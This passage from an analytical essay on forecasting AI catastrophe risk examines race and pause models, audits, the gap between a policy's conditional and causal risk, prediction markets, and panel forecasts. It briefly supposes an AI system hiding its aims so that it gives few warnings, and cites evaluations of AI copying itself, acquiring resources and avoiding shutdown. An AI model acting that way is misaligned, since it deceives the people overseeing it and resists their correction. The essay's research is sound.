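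The risk of catastrophe is then 99% under the race, 94% under the pause, and 99% under both the ceiling and the higher safety share. The ceiling no longer visibly raises the risk, because the follower almost always causes a catastrophe anyway. The higher safety share had seemed to cut the risk by 23 points, but that benefit is no longer visible. The best policy in the table is now for the leader to go extremely slowly, spending less than 1% of its computing power on capability research. The follower learns mostly from the leader, so it slows down too and has time to accumulate safety knowledge.

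Sharing that knowledge matters more in this case than anything else the leader does. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk under the pause is 47% instead of 94%. If both countries pause for two years, the risk is 7% if the first arrival ends the danger and 79% if it doesn't. A forecaster using the model therefore needs to estimate the probability that the winner will be able and willing to end the risk from the other country, which depends as much on military and political power as on AI safety.

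### From a reversal to a probability

The ceiling changes the risk by −10 points with no rival and by +17 points with a racing one. If q is the probability that a rival races, the expected change is

−10 × (1 − q) + 17 × q = −10 + 27q

which is zero when q is about 0.37. This is a break-even weight, except that the probability now belongs to a rival's behaviour and not directly to the sign of the policy. The rule that research must use older models lowers the risk by 7 points without a rival and raises it by 7 with one, so its break-even point is 0.5.

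Uncertainty about whether the first arrival ends the danger changes the threshold. Suppose there is an even chance that it does. If the rival races, the ceiling then adds 17 points half of the time and nothing the other half, or 8.5 on average. The expected change becomes −10 + 18.5q, so the ceiling lowers the risk if q is below 0.54.

The figures of 75% and 65% exclude the follower, so "no racing rival" means no foreign danger of any kind. A real rival might develop more slowly and still be dangerous. Gan also tests only one ceiling, and a government could combine it with measures that slow diffusion.

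Most importantly, this calculation omits the ceiling's possible effect on q. Suppose q is 0.5. The risk is 77.5% without the ceiling and 81% with it, so the policy seems harmful. But if the ceiling reassured the rival enough to lower q to 0.3, the risk would be 74.6%, and the policy would help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing has the opposite effect, making a country's opponents more likely to race too. In Gan's simulations, the follower races regardless of what the leader does.

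### A pause while computing power keeps growing

A pause by both countries avoids the follower problem for as long as both comply. But computing power continues to accumulate during the pause, which would let a follower that cheats catch up faster. In Gan's calibration, a follower that secretly resumed development at the start of a joint pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen systems. If it resumed after one year of compliance, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The time available to detect and respond to cheating therefore falls by about half in two years, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

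Gan models this as a game. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from an open race, 3.2 from a breakout that the other side doesn't answer, and 0.6 from waiting while the other side breaks out. If a breakout is detected in time, the country that attempted it ends up in the race. A country therefore gains nothing by breaking out if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

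As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that 32%. With the costs Gan chose, inspection eventually cancels out the countries' gains from cooperating, and the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the inspection cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the agreement also commits the follower to the leader's level of safety research, the pause remains worthwhile for 25.5 months.

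If a forecast includes the chance that restraint collapses, this is a reason to let that yearly chance rise during a pause. A constant 5% a year would probably be too high for the first year and too low for the third.

The dates deserve little confidence because the payoffs are invented and the game assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the frozen leader. But the leader still finishes first if it resumes on schedule after 36 months, so the follower gains nothing from that breakout if only finishing first matters.

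Greater danger doesn't always make the agreement stronger either. When Gan replaces the milder risks in the game with the scenario's own, including an 80% risk from a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by restarting. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, so no amount of inspection can deter the follower. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is then worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

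### Audits without a speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies the same model to three companies in one country. They compete for a commercial prize, so their race is part of the no-response baseline, and the response is any rule that a government or the industry adds. Each company gains from arriving early but counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates. It will accept a month of delay only if this lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083, but under a rule that bound all three, a month of delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of 0.0025.

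An audit regime that doesn't regulate speed, such as the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, doesn't change that calculation. Gan represents stronger safety work by raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25%. The companies respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

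Audits could instead make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies didn't speed up, but they do, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

The audits still lower the risk, although the race changes by how much. This conclusion applies to audits that only improve safety work. The model doesn't include inspectors who find a dangerous system and block its release, and if inspectors did this often, the audits would amount to a speed limit.

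Publishing research could slow a race between domestic companies but intensify one between countries. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. But published discoveries also reach foreign rivals. In the two-country model, halving diffusion to the trailing country allows a longer safe pause and lowers the global risk from 29% to 18%.

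### What rivals know about each other

More information about rivals can also raise or lower the risk. The standard starting point is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, the danger can rise when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other.

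A version with two teams shows why. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its capability by one unit. The team that wins causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is its own safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if the other team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is *enmity*, which is 1 if a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

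Suppose the teams know that one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can narrowly overtake it by choosing s − Δ. The follower gains from this if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity, so the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), s is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, s rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%.

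Now suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that neither team knows its own capability or the other's. With full enmity, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. If they can observe each other's capability as well as their own, the average risk is 67%, because they know when the race is close, which is when the leader has the most reason to cut safety.

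One objection to this model is that its payoffs never make a disaster worse than losing to a hated rival. If a disaster lowers each team's payoff by an extra C, where a safe win is worth 1, the follower has more to lose from overtaking recklessly and the leader's safety level rises to Δ(1 + C)/e. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of Δ = 0.2 and C = 2, the risk falls from 80% to 40%, and with C = 4 it falls to zero.

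Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) studies the same question for states. According to Gan's summary, they solve for safety choices under different information about national capabilities, mainly to learn how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect the risk. In the two-team example, the team with the slightest advantage wins. If luck matters more, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by less, so learning that the race is close should raise the risk less.

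The best reply to both race models is that a real race lasts for years, and rivals who can see each other can also respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. A slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Transparency lowers the risk in this model because it lets each firm check that the other is still holding back.

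Some behavioural evidence supports both mechanisms. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants adjusted their choices to their opponent's earlier ones. The first finding suggests that showing people they are losing is dangerous, and the second suggests that rivals can reciprocate visible restraint. People playing a simple game are weak evidence about governments, but a forecaster who expects transparency to help should at least ask whether rivals have the time and means to respond to what they see.

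### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

Fudenberg and Koh also find that whether firms race depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone). At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. This supports the idea that the feedback from perceived risk could change sign as the danger grows.

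*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. Each state's choice depends mainly on C, the loss from a catastrophe on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

Their formulas give two thresholds for C when evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all race whose outcome is fairly predictable. Whatever the other does, each state races if C is below about 1.6 and pauses if C is above about 8.9. In between, each wants to match the other, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

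States with unequal capabilities can make different choices. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader is already likely to win and mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe, while the follower has little chance of winning unless it races.

This answers the claim that states must always race, but Roussel and colleagues assume, rather than show, that a moratorium lowers the risk. In their model, a state that pauses can win without any danger, so even a one-sided pause between equals lowers the risk from 15% to about 12%. In Gan's model, a leader that pauses still has dangerous systems and a follower that is catching up, so a pause can raise or lower the risk. Roussel and colleagues also leave verification out of the game and let the race end with the first success, although they list a continuing race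 among their limitations.

Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that states are taking loss of control more seriously. But a state that becomes more worried may move only from always racing to copying its rival. Forecasters who expect alarm to grow therefore shouldn't automatically shift all of the probability from racing to restraint.

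### Safety work that postpones a failure

Even safety research, which lowers the risk throughout Gan's model, has critics who think it could raise it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare it with giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
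3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

The authors present the conclusion as a puzzle rather than a settled recommendation. They extend the case in *AI Survival Stories* where a safety technology prevents a small disaster that might have stopped AI development.

Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies. Optimists hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, that near-perfect reliability gets harder and harder to achieve, and that even a temporary lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. Others hope to limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this can work when the same measure both prevents failures and limits their damage, like handles on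 the cliff that help the climber hold on and that she can grab if she falls.

The most convincing reply is that some safety work makes later systems less dangerous as well as postponing the first failure. In Gan's equation, knowledge gained early reduces the hazard at every higher level of capability. But the equation leaves out small accidents that could frighten people into stopping, so it can't represent Cappelen and colleagues' worry. A forecaster can include both effects in a simple tree.

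Suppose, as an invented example, that without extra safety work there is an 80% chance of a limited accident that makes people careful. The risk of catastrophe is 5% after such an accident and 20% without one, so the total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%. Extra safety work halves the chance of the accident to 40%, so the chance of getting no warning rises from 20% to 60%.

| Risk without a warning, after extra safety work | Total risk |
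|---|---|
| 20% (no lasting benefit) | 14% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 5% |

With these numbers, safety work has to halve the risk from later systems just to make up for the lost warnings. A method for understanding what AI systems are trying to do might well reduce the risk that much, but a patch that hides a fault until the next generation of systems could easily fall short. The result also depends on the assumption that an accident makes people careful. If an accident led governments to race instead, and the risk afterwards were 20% rather than 5%, accidents would not be useful warnings, and safety work would lower the total risk whenever it made later systems any safer.

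## Why the risk given a policy is not the effect of the policy

Governments are more likely to adopt strong measures against AI risk when the danger looks serious. Catastrophe can therefore be more common in futures with regulation than in futures without it, even if regulation always lowers the risk. In the same way, people who have just seen a cancer specialist are more likely to die of cancer than people who haven't.

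### Two worlds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that the world is *dangerous* and that otherwise it is *mild*. If nobody regulates AI, the risk of catastrophe is 50% in a dangerous world and 2% in a mild one. Regulation halves the risk in both. Nobody knows which world they are in, but dangerous worlds produce more warning signs, so governments regulate in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of mild ones.

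| Case | Probability | Risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, regulation | 24% | 25% | 6.00% |
| Dangerous, no regulation | 6% | 50% | 3.00% |
| Mild, regulation | 14% | 1% | 0.14% |
| Mild, no regulation | 56% | 2% | 1.12% |
| Headline probability | 100% | | 10.26% |

Governments regulate in 38% of futures. Those futures contribute 6.14 percentage points of risk, so the risk given regulation is 6.14/38, or 16.2%. The other 62% contribute 4.12 points, so the risk given no regulation is 6.6%.

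If nobody ever regulated, the risk would be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 2%, or 16.4%, and regulation brings it down to 10.3%. The risk is still more than twice as high in futures with regulation as in those without it, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of regulation, because 63% of the futures with regulation are dangerous, against about 10% of those without it.

### Learning that it happened and making it happen

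The 16.2% is the right estimate for someone who learns that governments have regulated AI and knows nothing else about the danger, but not for someone deciding whether to regulate, because choosing to regulate doesn't make the world any more likely to be dangerous.

Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(C | R) is the probability of catastrophe given that regulation happened, and P(C | do(R)) is the probability if someone made it happen whatever the state of the world. Here P(C | do(R)) is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 1%, or 8.2%. If someone prevented regulation in the same way, the probability would be 16.4%. Regulation would therefore lower the risk by 8.2 points, even though P(C | R) is 9.5 points higher than P(C | no R).

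An essay on prediction markets, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, splits such a gap into what a policy signals and its effect. The futures in which governments regulate would have had a 32.3% risk without regulation, 25.7 points more than the other futures. Regulation lowers that risk by 16.2 points, which leaves the gap of 9.5 points.

Medical researchers know the problem well. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself may reduce the risk only a little.

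Conditional risks can also make a policy look better than it is. In a fictional example from *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, an event has a 5% chance, and a new law would raise that to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The president commissions a study and signs the law only if the study shows that the larger figure is correct. The event then has a 10% chance given the law, but a 9% chance if someone imposed the law without the study. If governments adopt AI rules mainly when they have good evidence that the rules will work, the same selection would exaggerate the benefit of imposing those rules elsewhere.

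### What each figure is good for

Forecasters need the conditional risks to calculate a headline probability. In the example, 38% × 16.2% + 62% × 6.6% gives the correct 10.3%. Using the causal risks of 8.2% and 16.4% with the same weights gives 13.3%, which is too high because the calculation doesn't account for governments regulating mostly where regulation matters most.

The conditional risks do not give the no-response baseline. The 6.6% is the risk in futures where people mostly saw little reason to respond, whereas the baseline is 16.4%.

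They also give a wrong estimate of what a campaign for regulation would achieve. Moving 10 points of branch weight from "no regulation" to "regulation" seems to raise the headline probability from 10.3% to 11.2%. But if a campaign made regulation 10 points more likely in each world, the headline probability would fall to 9.4%.

This affects the branches taken from *AI 2040*, where Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 28% under a verified deal with China and 75% under a race. If governments would agree to a deal only after frightening evidence, deals would occur mostly in dangerous worlds, and the 47-point gap would understate how much a deal helps. If they would agree only where the technical problems looked manageable, the gap would overstate it. Moving probability between the branches therefore measures the benefit of campaigning for a deal only if Lifland's two estimates are for equally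 dangerous worlds.

### Can a market estimate the effect?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price is roughly the traders' probability. A *conditional* market cancels all bets unless some other event happens first. In the two-world example, well-informed traders would price catastrophe at about 16 cents if governments regulate and 7 cents if they don't. (Nobody could collect after a real catastrophe, so an actual market would have to use a smaller disaster as a proxy.)

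The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that conditional markets should advise decision-makers, an idea he later called *futarchy* when applied to government. His early slides, *Conditional Markets*, compare the probability of war if the United States moves troops with the probability if it doesn't, and already list "decision selection bias" as a problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, argues that this problem could lead a society run by such markets to choose wrongly. In a similar example from Dynomight, an American president declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and traders raise the probability of nuclear war partly because the declaration suggests that he is in an aggressive mood and might take other risks.

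Hanson and his critics disagree about whether the bias remains when market prices determine the decision. Dynomight argues that it does, using two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Whichever coin has the higher price at the close is flipped, and all bets on the other are cancelled. Traders should pay more for coin B, although it is slightly less likely to land heads. If it always lands tails, somebody may find out before the close and push its price below A's, in which case bets on B are refunded. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close, traders had already priced B far above A.

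In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. In Bailey's market, prices at the close did reflect the true effects. Hanson therefore proposes letting market prices determine the decision at an announced moment, or letting the decision-makers trade on what they know. If the timing is uncertain, "wait" can be a third option at each possible decision point. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he uses a simple model of firing a chief executive to argue that the bias rarely reverses the market's advice.

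*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* rejects this defence. In its example, a bailout would help the economy, but traders expect governments to approve bailouts when a crisis is coming. They therefore bet that the economy will do badly if the bailout is approved, and the market rejects a useful policy. Shared beliefs could sustain this pattern even when the market decides the policy. But the essay's formulas assume a fixed correlation between approval and the state of the economy. They show how much bias that correlation would cause, but not that the correlation would arise if the market made the decision. The main real-world evidence is also weak. Some conditional markets at Ford overpriced unpopular car features, but Ford may have cancelled bets on features it never showed to customers.

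This disagreement matters little for AI policy, because both sides agree that advisory conditional markets can be badly biased when the decision-maker knows things the traders don't. Conditional markets on AI policy would be advisory, since a president deciding whether to regulate won't hand the decision to a market. The president may also have secret assessments of the danger and is unlikely to trade on them.

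### Choosing at random, or asking later

Randomising the decision would break the link between danger and policy. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes cancelling 99.9% of the markets and letting decision-makers use the prices in those markets freely. In the other 0.1%, they would choose at random and the bets would pay out. Traders would profit only by predicting what happens after a random choice, so prices should estimate the policy's causal effect. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* proposed an earlier version in 2022, with a 5% chance of a random decision.

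Random choice also addresses dishonest trading. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets a fully informed trader can profit by causing a worse decision. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward honest reports, but giving every option some chance of being chosen can. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that decision-makers must then sometimes take actions they expect to be worse.

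Rare payouts may also make manipulation cheaper. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical bad contractor that pushes up its own price in a market where 1% of bets pay out. If officials usually follow the price, the contractor could risk about 160 times the value of the contract and still break even. Defenders answer that larger subsidies would attract traders to bet against the contractor. In any case, nobody is likely to settle a national AI law by lottery, let alone a race between two countries. One commenter on the proposal noted that the method gives causal estimates only for the actions of people who agree to take part.

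In *Mantic Monday* (2026), Scott Alexander suggests using secondary markets to avoid randomising. Traders would predict today what the conditional prices will be on the day before the decision, when most of the facts that influence it should be public. In his example, Democratic policies would add 3 points more to GDP than Republican ones, but an oil discovery would raise GDP and help Republicans win. Ordinary conditional markets show a difference of only 1.4 points, while the secondary markets show the correct 3.

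The same method works in the two-world example if the danger becomes public before governments decide. In a dangerous world, the day-before prices would be 25 cents with regulation and 50 cents without it. In a mild world, they would be 1 cent and 2 cents. Weighted by each world's probability, the prices average 8.2 cents with regulation and 16.4 cents without it, which are the causal risks. Alexander admits that the method can fail if something still unknown to traders affects both the decision and the outcome. With AI, how hard a system is to control could easily stay hidden until after the decision.

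### Modelling the hidden danger

Forecasters can do the same averaging without a market if they include the level of danger in the model. They need to estimate how likely each level is, how alarming it would look to governments, how governments would respond, and what effect that response would have at each level.

A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, can represent these estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists two advantages of such networks. They make the causal structure explicit, and modellers can update them as evidence arrives. The paper also warns that well-calibrated numbers are hard to get from experts. Even a model with two danger levels, two appearances (alarming or calm) and two responses needs nine numbers.

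The wording of the questions matters more than the software. An expert asked "What is the risk if the United States regulates frontier AI?" could reasonably answer 16.2% or 8.2%, and a panel's answers may mix the two. A better question specifies the level of danger first: "Suppose that advanced AI turns out to be very hard to control. What is the risk if a licensing law fails by one vote, and what is it if the law passes by one vote?" Because the vote is close, the expert should not treat the law's passage as further evidence of danger.

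Holding the danger fixed also helps when the forecast changes the response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts social distancing and so turns out wrong. Forecasters can avoid this by giving a separate prediction for each response, as climate scientists do for different levels of pollution. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome.

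The last condition fails when the danger is hidden. Suppose a frightening forecast makes governments regulate in 60% of mild worlds instead of 20%. The overall risk given regulation falls from 16.2% to 9.7%, although regulation is no more effective. Within each kind of world, that risk stays the same, at 25% in dangerous worlds and 1% in mild ones, so those are the estimates worth publishing.

### When people misjudge the danger

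Governments respond to the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. A dangerous AI system that hid its aims well might give few warnings, and governments might then not respond. A clumsy system that posed little danger might cause many visible accidents and lead governments to overreact.

Suppose the response still halves the risk in dangerous worlds, but in mild worlds it is a panicked crash programme that triples the risk from 2% to 6%.

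| Response in dangerous worlds | Response in mild worlds | Headline probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 14.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 17.1% |
| 0% | 100% | 19.2% |

If people judge the danger correctly 80% of the time, overreactions hardly matter, because they are rare and the risk in mild worlds stays low. Responses raise the total risk above the 16.4% baseline only if people are right less than about 27% of the time, which would require appearances to be misleading. But if overreaction raised the mild world's risk to 12%, responses would increase the total risk once people were right less than 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

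When people are right only 20% of the time, as in the 17.1% row, the risk is 7.8% given a response and 32.3% given none. Responses have raised the total risk here, even though these two figures make them seem to prevent most catastrophes. Forcing the same response on every world would still lower the risk to 11.7%. A policy that lowers risk on average can therefore raise the headline probability if governments mostly adopt it in worlds where it increases the risk.

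### How correlation moves the headline probability

The correlation between danger and response changes the forecast even if the policy's overall probability and effectiveness stay the same. In the next table, regulation again halves the risk in both worlds, and its overall probability remains 38%.

| Regulation in dangerous worlds | Regulation in mild worlds | Risk given regulation | Risk given none | Headline probability |
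|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 14.6% |
| 38% | 38% | 8.2% | 16.4% | 13.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 11% | 19.9% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The headline probability is lowest in the row where regulation looks most harmful. If regulation removes a share s of the risk and has an overall probability of q, then

P(C) = P₀(1 − sq) − s × cov

where cov is the covariance between a world's baseline risk and its chance of regulation, a measure of how far the two rise together. In the original example, the first term is 13.3% and the covariance removes another 3 points.

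A correlation between the response and the danger can also shift the forecast when the response is as likely to help as to harm. Suppose that racing raises the risk by half, restraint lowers it by half, and each has an overall probability of 50%. If neither depends on the danger, the headline probability equals the baseline of 16.4%. If racing happens in 70% of dangerous worlds and correspondingly fewer mild ones, the headline probability rises to 19.3%. If restraint happens in 70% of dangerous worlds instead, it falls to 13.5%. The curvature of the odds scale does not cause these shifts. Forecasters who think that racing and restraint are equally likely still have to judge which is more common when AI is hard to control.

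## What evidence can set the odds of racing and restraint

A branch weight is an estimate of how likely governments and companies are to respond in a particular way once AI frightens them. To set it, forecasters can look at what these actors have done so far, ask experts what they expect, watch people play out a simulated crisis, or study an earlier technology that caused alarm. The evidence is thin, partly because it is often unclear whether an event counts as racing, restraint or neither.

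### The record so far

The table lists four recent reactions to the prospect of very powerful AI, two from each side of the argument.

| Date | Actor | Trigger | Response | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Competition with China | Advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) | None by itself |
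| 2025 | US government | Competition with China | AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" in its title | Meant to speed development up |
| July 2026 | AI Futures Project | Fear of superintelligence | Proposed a verified US-China slowdown until 2040 | None unless governments adopt it |
| September 2026 | Six AI and chip companies | Calls for restraint | Signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No limit on speed |

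A simple count of these, which would give racing and restraint 50% each, is a poor basis for the odds. The commission and the AI Futures Project could only make recommendations, and the title of a government plan is a statement of intent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the slowdown proposal, told Axios' *First look* that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. The same article describes a gridlocked Congress and a Trump administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. Vice President JD Vance had read the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, so warnings can apparently reach the top of a government, but this doesn't show that they change its policy.

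The accord is the only entry in which frontier developers commit to anything. As Gan describes it, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties for breaking the agreement. In his model, audits of this kind don't slow the race. He also finds that when one company slows to the pace a common rule would impose, its rivals slow down only part of the way. A forecaster who records an act of restraint should therefore also record whether it binds every major developer.

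Talk of a race is equally hard to interpret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that many people in the United States now believe a race is under way. *Against racing to AGI* says the rhetoric has shifted but questions whether countries are actually racing to AGI. Companies have their own reasons for using this language. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its competition with China. A company that wanted fewer rules might say this whatever it thought about the danger of AI.

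Such talk could still help cause a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of a *security dilemma*, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind. If Chinese officials believe American claims about a race, they may speed up even if the claims are false.

Whether a programme counts as a policy response also depends on what prompted it. If the commission wanted AGI mainly for economic or military advantage, a programme based on its advice would belong in the no-response baseline. But its published advice is also consistent with a fear of AGI in Chinese hands, and the commission's members may well have had both motives.

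A record like this can at most help to estimate how likely developers are to speed up or slow down. Forecasters still need a separate estimate of the risk in each case, because pace alone does not determine risk. The accord could make AI safer without slowing anyone down if the audits catch dangerous mistakes. A government crash programme would speed up development but might also protect models from theft.

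### What a panel of forecasters expected

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and in video calls, and looked for events that would change their minds. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the study, and the median sceptic spent 80.

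Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the study, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants also estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and what the risk would be if each event happened. The researchers calculated the risk if each event did not happen.

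Each figure in the table is a separate median for its group, so the figures in a row don't have to average to the group's overall forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| International safety body that includes the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
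| New AI regulation | 36% / 50% | 18% / 27.8% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| US rules requiring tests before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

The first column contains weights for particular kinds of restraint, and the groups differ widely on some of them. The concerned participants thought the United States would probably require testing, while the sceptics thought it probably wouldn't, but the median member of each group would not have changed their risk estimate whether or not testing was required. Both groups thought a pause very unlikely, although the concerned group's median risk estimate was less than half as high with a pause as without one.

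Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants considered both the effects of each event and what it would reveal about the state of the world. For instance, they note that governments might pass regulations because AI had developed in a worrying way. This is the same selection problem that makes the risk given a policy differ from the policy's effect. The gap between 9% and 21.8% therefore probably doesn't measure only what a pause achieves. If it did, raising the chance of a pause from 5% to 20% would lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points.

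Despite that problem, nobody in either group would have raised their estimate after news of regulation. All 11 concerned participants would have lowered theirs, as would six of the 11 sceptics, and the other five sceptics would have left theirs unchanged. This is useful evidence that informed people with very different views expect a world with AI regulation to be at least as safe as one without it.

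The table is much weaker evidence about the total effect of alarm, because its policies are all forms of restraint. It includes no crash programme and no decision to drop safety rules for fear of falling behind. The closest event to a hostile race is war between major powers, which would have roughly doubled the concerned group's estimate. A forecaster who used only the policy questions would model several kinds of restraint and no racing.

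### A disaster that could go either way

One of the study's questions comes closer to testing the reaction to alarm. It was about two separate events in which AI kills large numbers of people, with more deaths in the second. Participants answered one version of the question in about ten minutes and another in about an hour.

| Time per forecast | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Concerned participants who would raise / lower their estimate | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
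|---|---|---|---|
| About ten minutes | 37% / 23.3% | 6 / 2 | 0.32% / 0.10% |
| About an hour | 17% / 23.4% | 3 / 4 | 1.30% / 0.10% |

The disasters raised the concerned group's median in the quick version but lowered it in the longer one, perhaps because participants had more time to think about how governments would react. Only seven or eight concerned participants answered each version, and not necessarily the same ones, so one or two people could have reversed the direction of the change. Even so, the concerned group did not agree on whether such disasters would be a bad sign.

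The sceptics became more worried in both versions. They had doubted that AI would be so dangerous by 2030 and had expected society to respond well to early harm, so two worsening disasters would have shown them wrong about both.

In a related question, participants were asked what they would think if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One concerned participant said this would make a good policy response more likely but also mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, and added, "I don't know how it all washes out." Another said that if people expect AI to have a very large economic impact, safety agreements become harder because access to the best models may be a strategic advantage.

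A sceptic described a "warning paradox" in which his forecast was low partly because he expected other people's high forecasts to lead to more safety work. If everyone adopted his forecast, some of the work that justified it might not be done.

Real events also changed some forecasts during the study. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none of them raised theirs. Three of the six cited policy responses as the reason, while regulators and the public were reacting to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking about regulation, which they had not really included in their original model.

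A forecaster who discovers a missing policy response and lowers the estimated risk to reflect its benefit has still left out the harm it might do. The participants whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote on these three changes cite slowdown, regulation and people taking the danger seriously. None mentions that the same attention might intensify a race. They may have considered and dismissed that possibility, but the quotations don't show whether they did.

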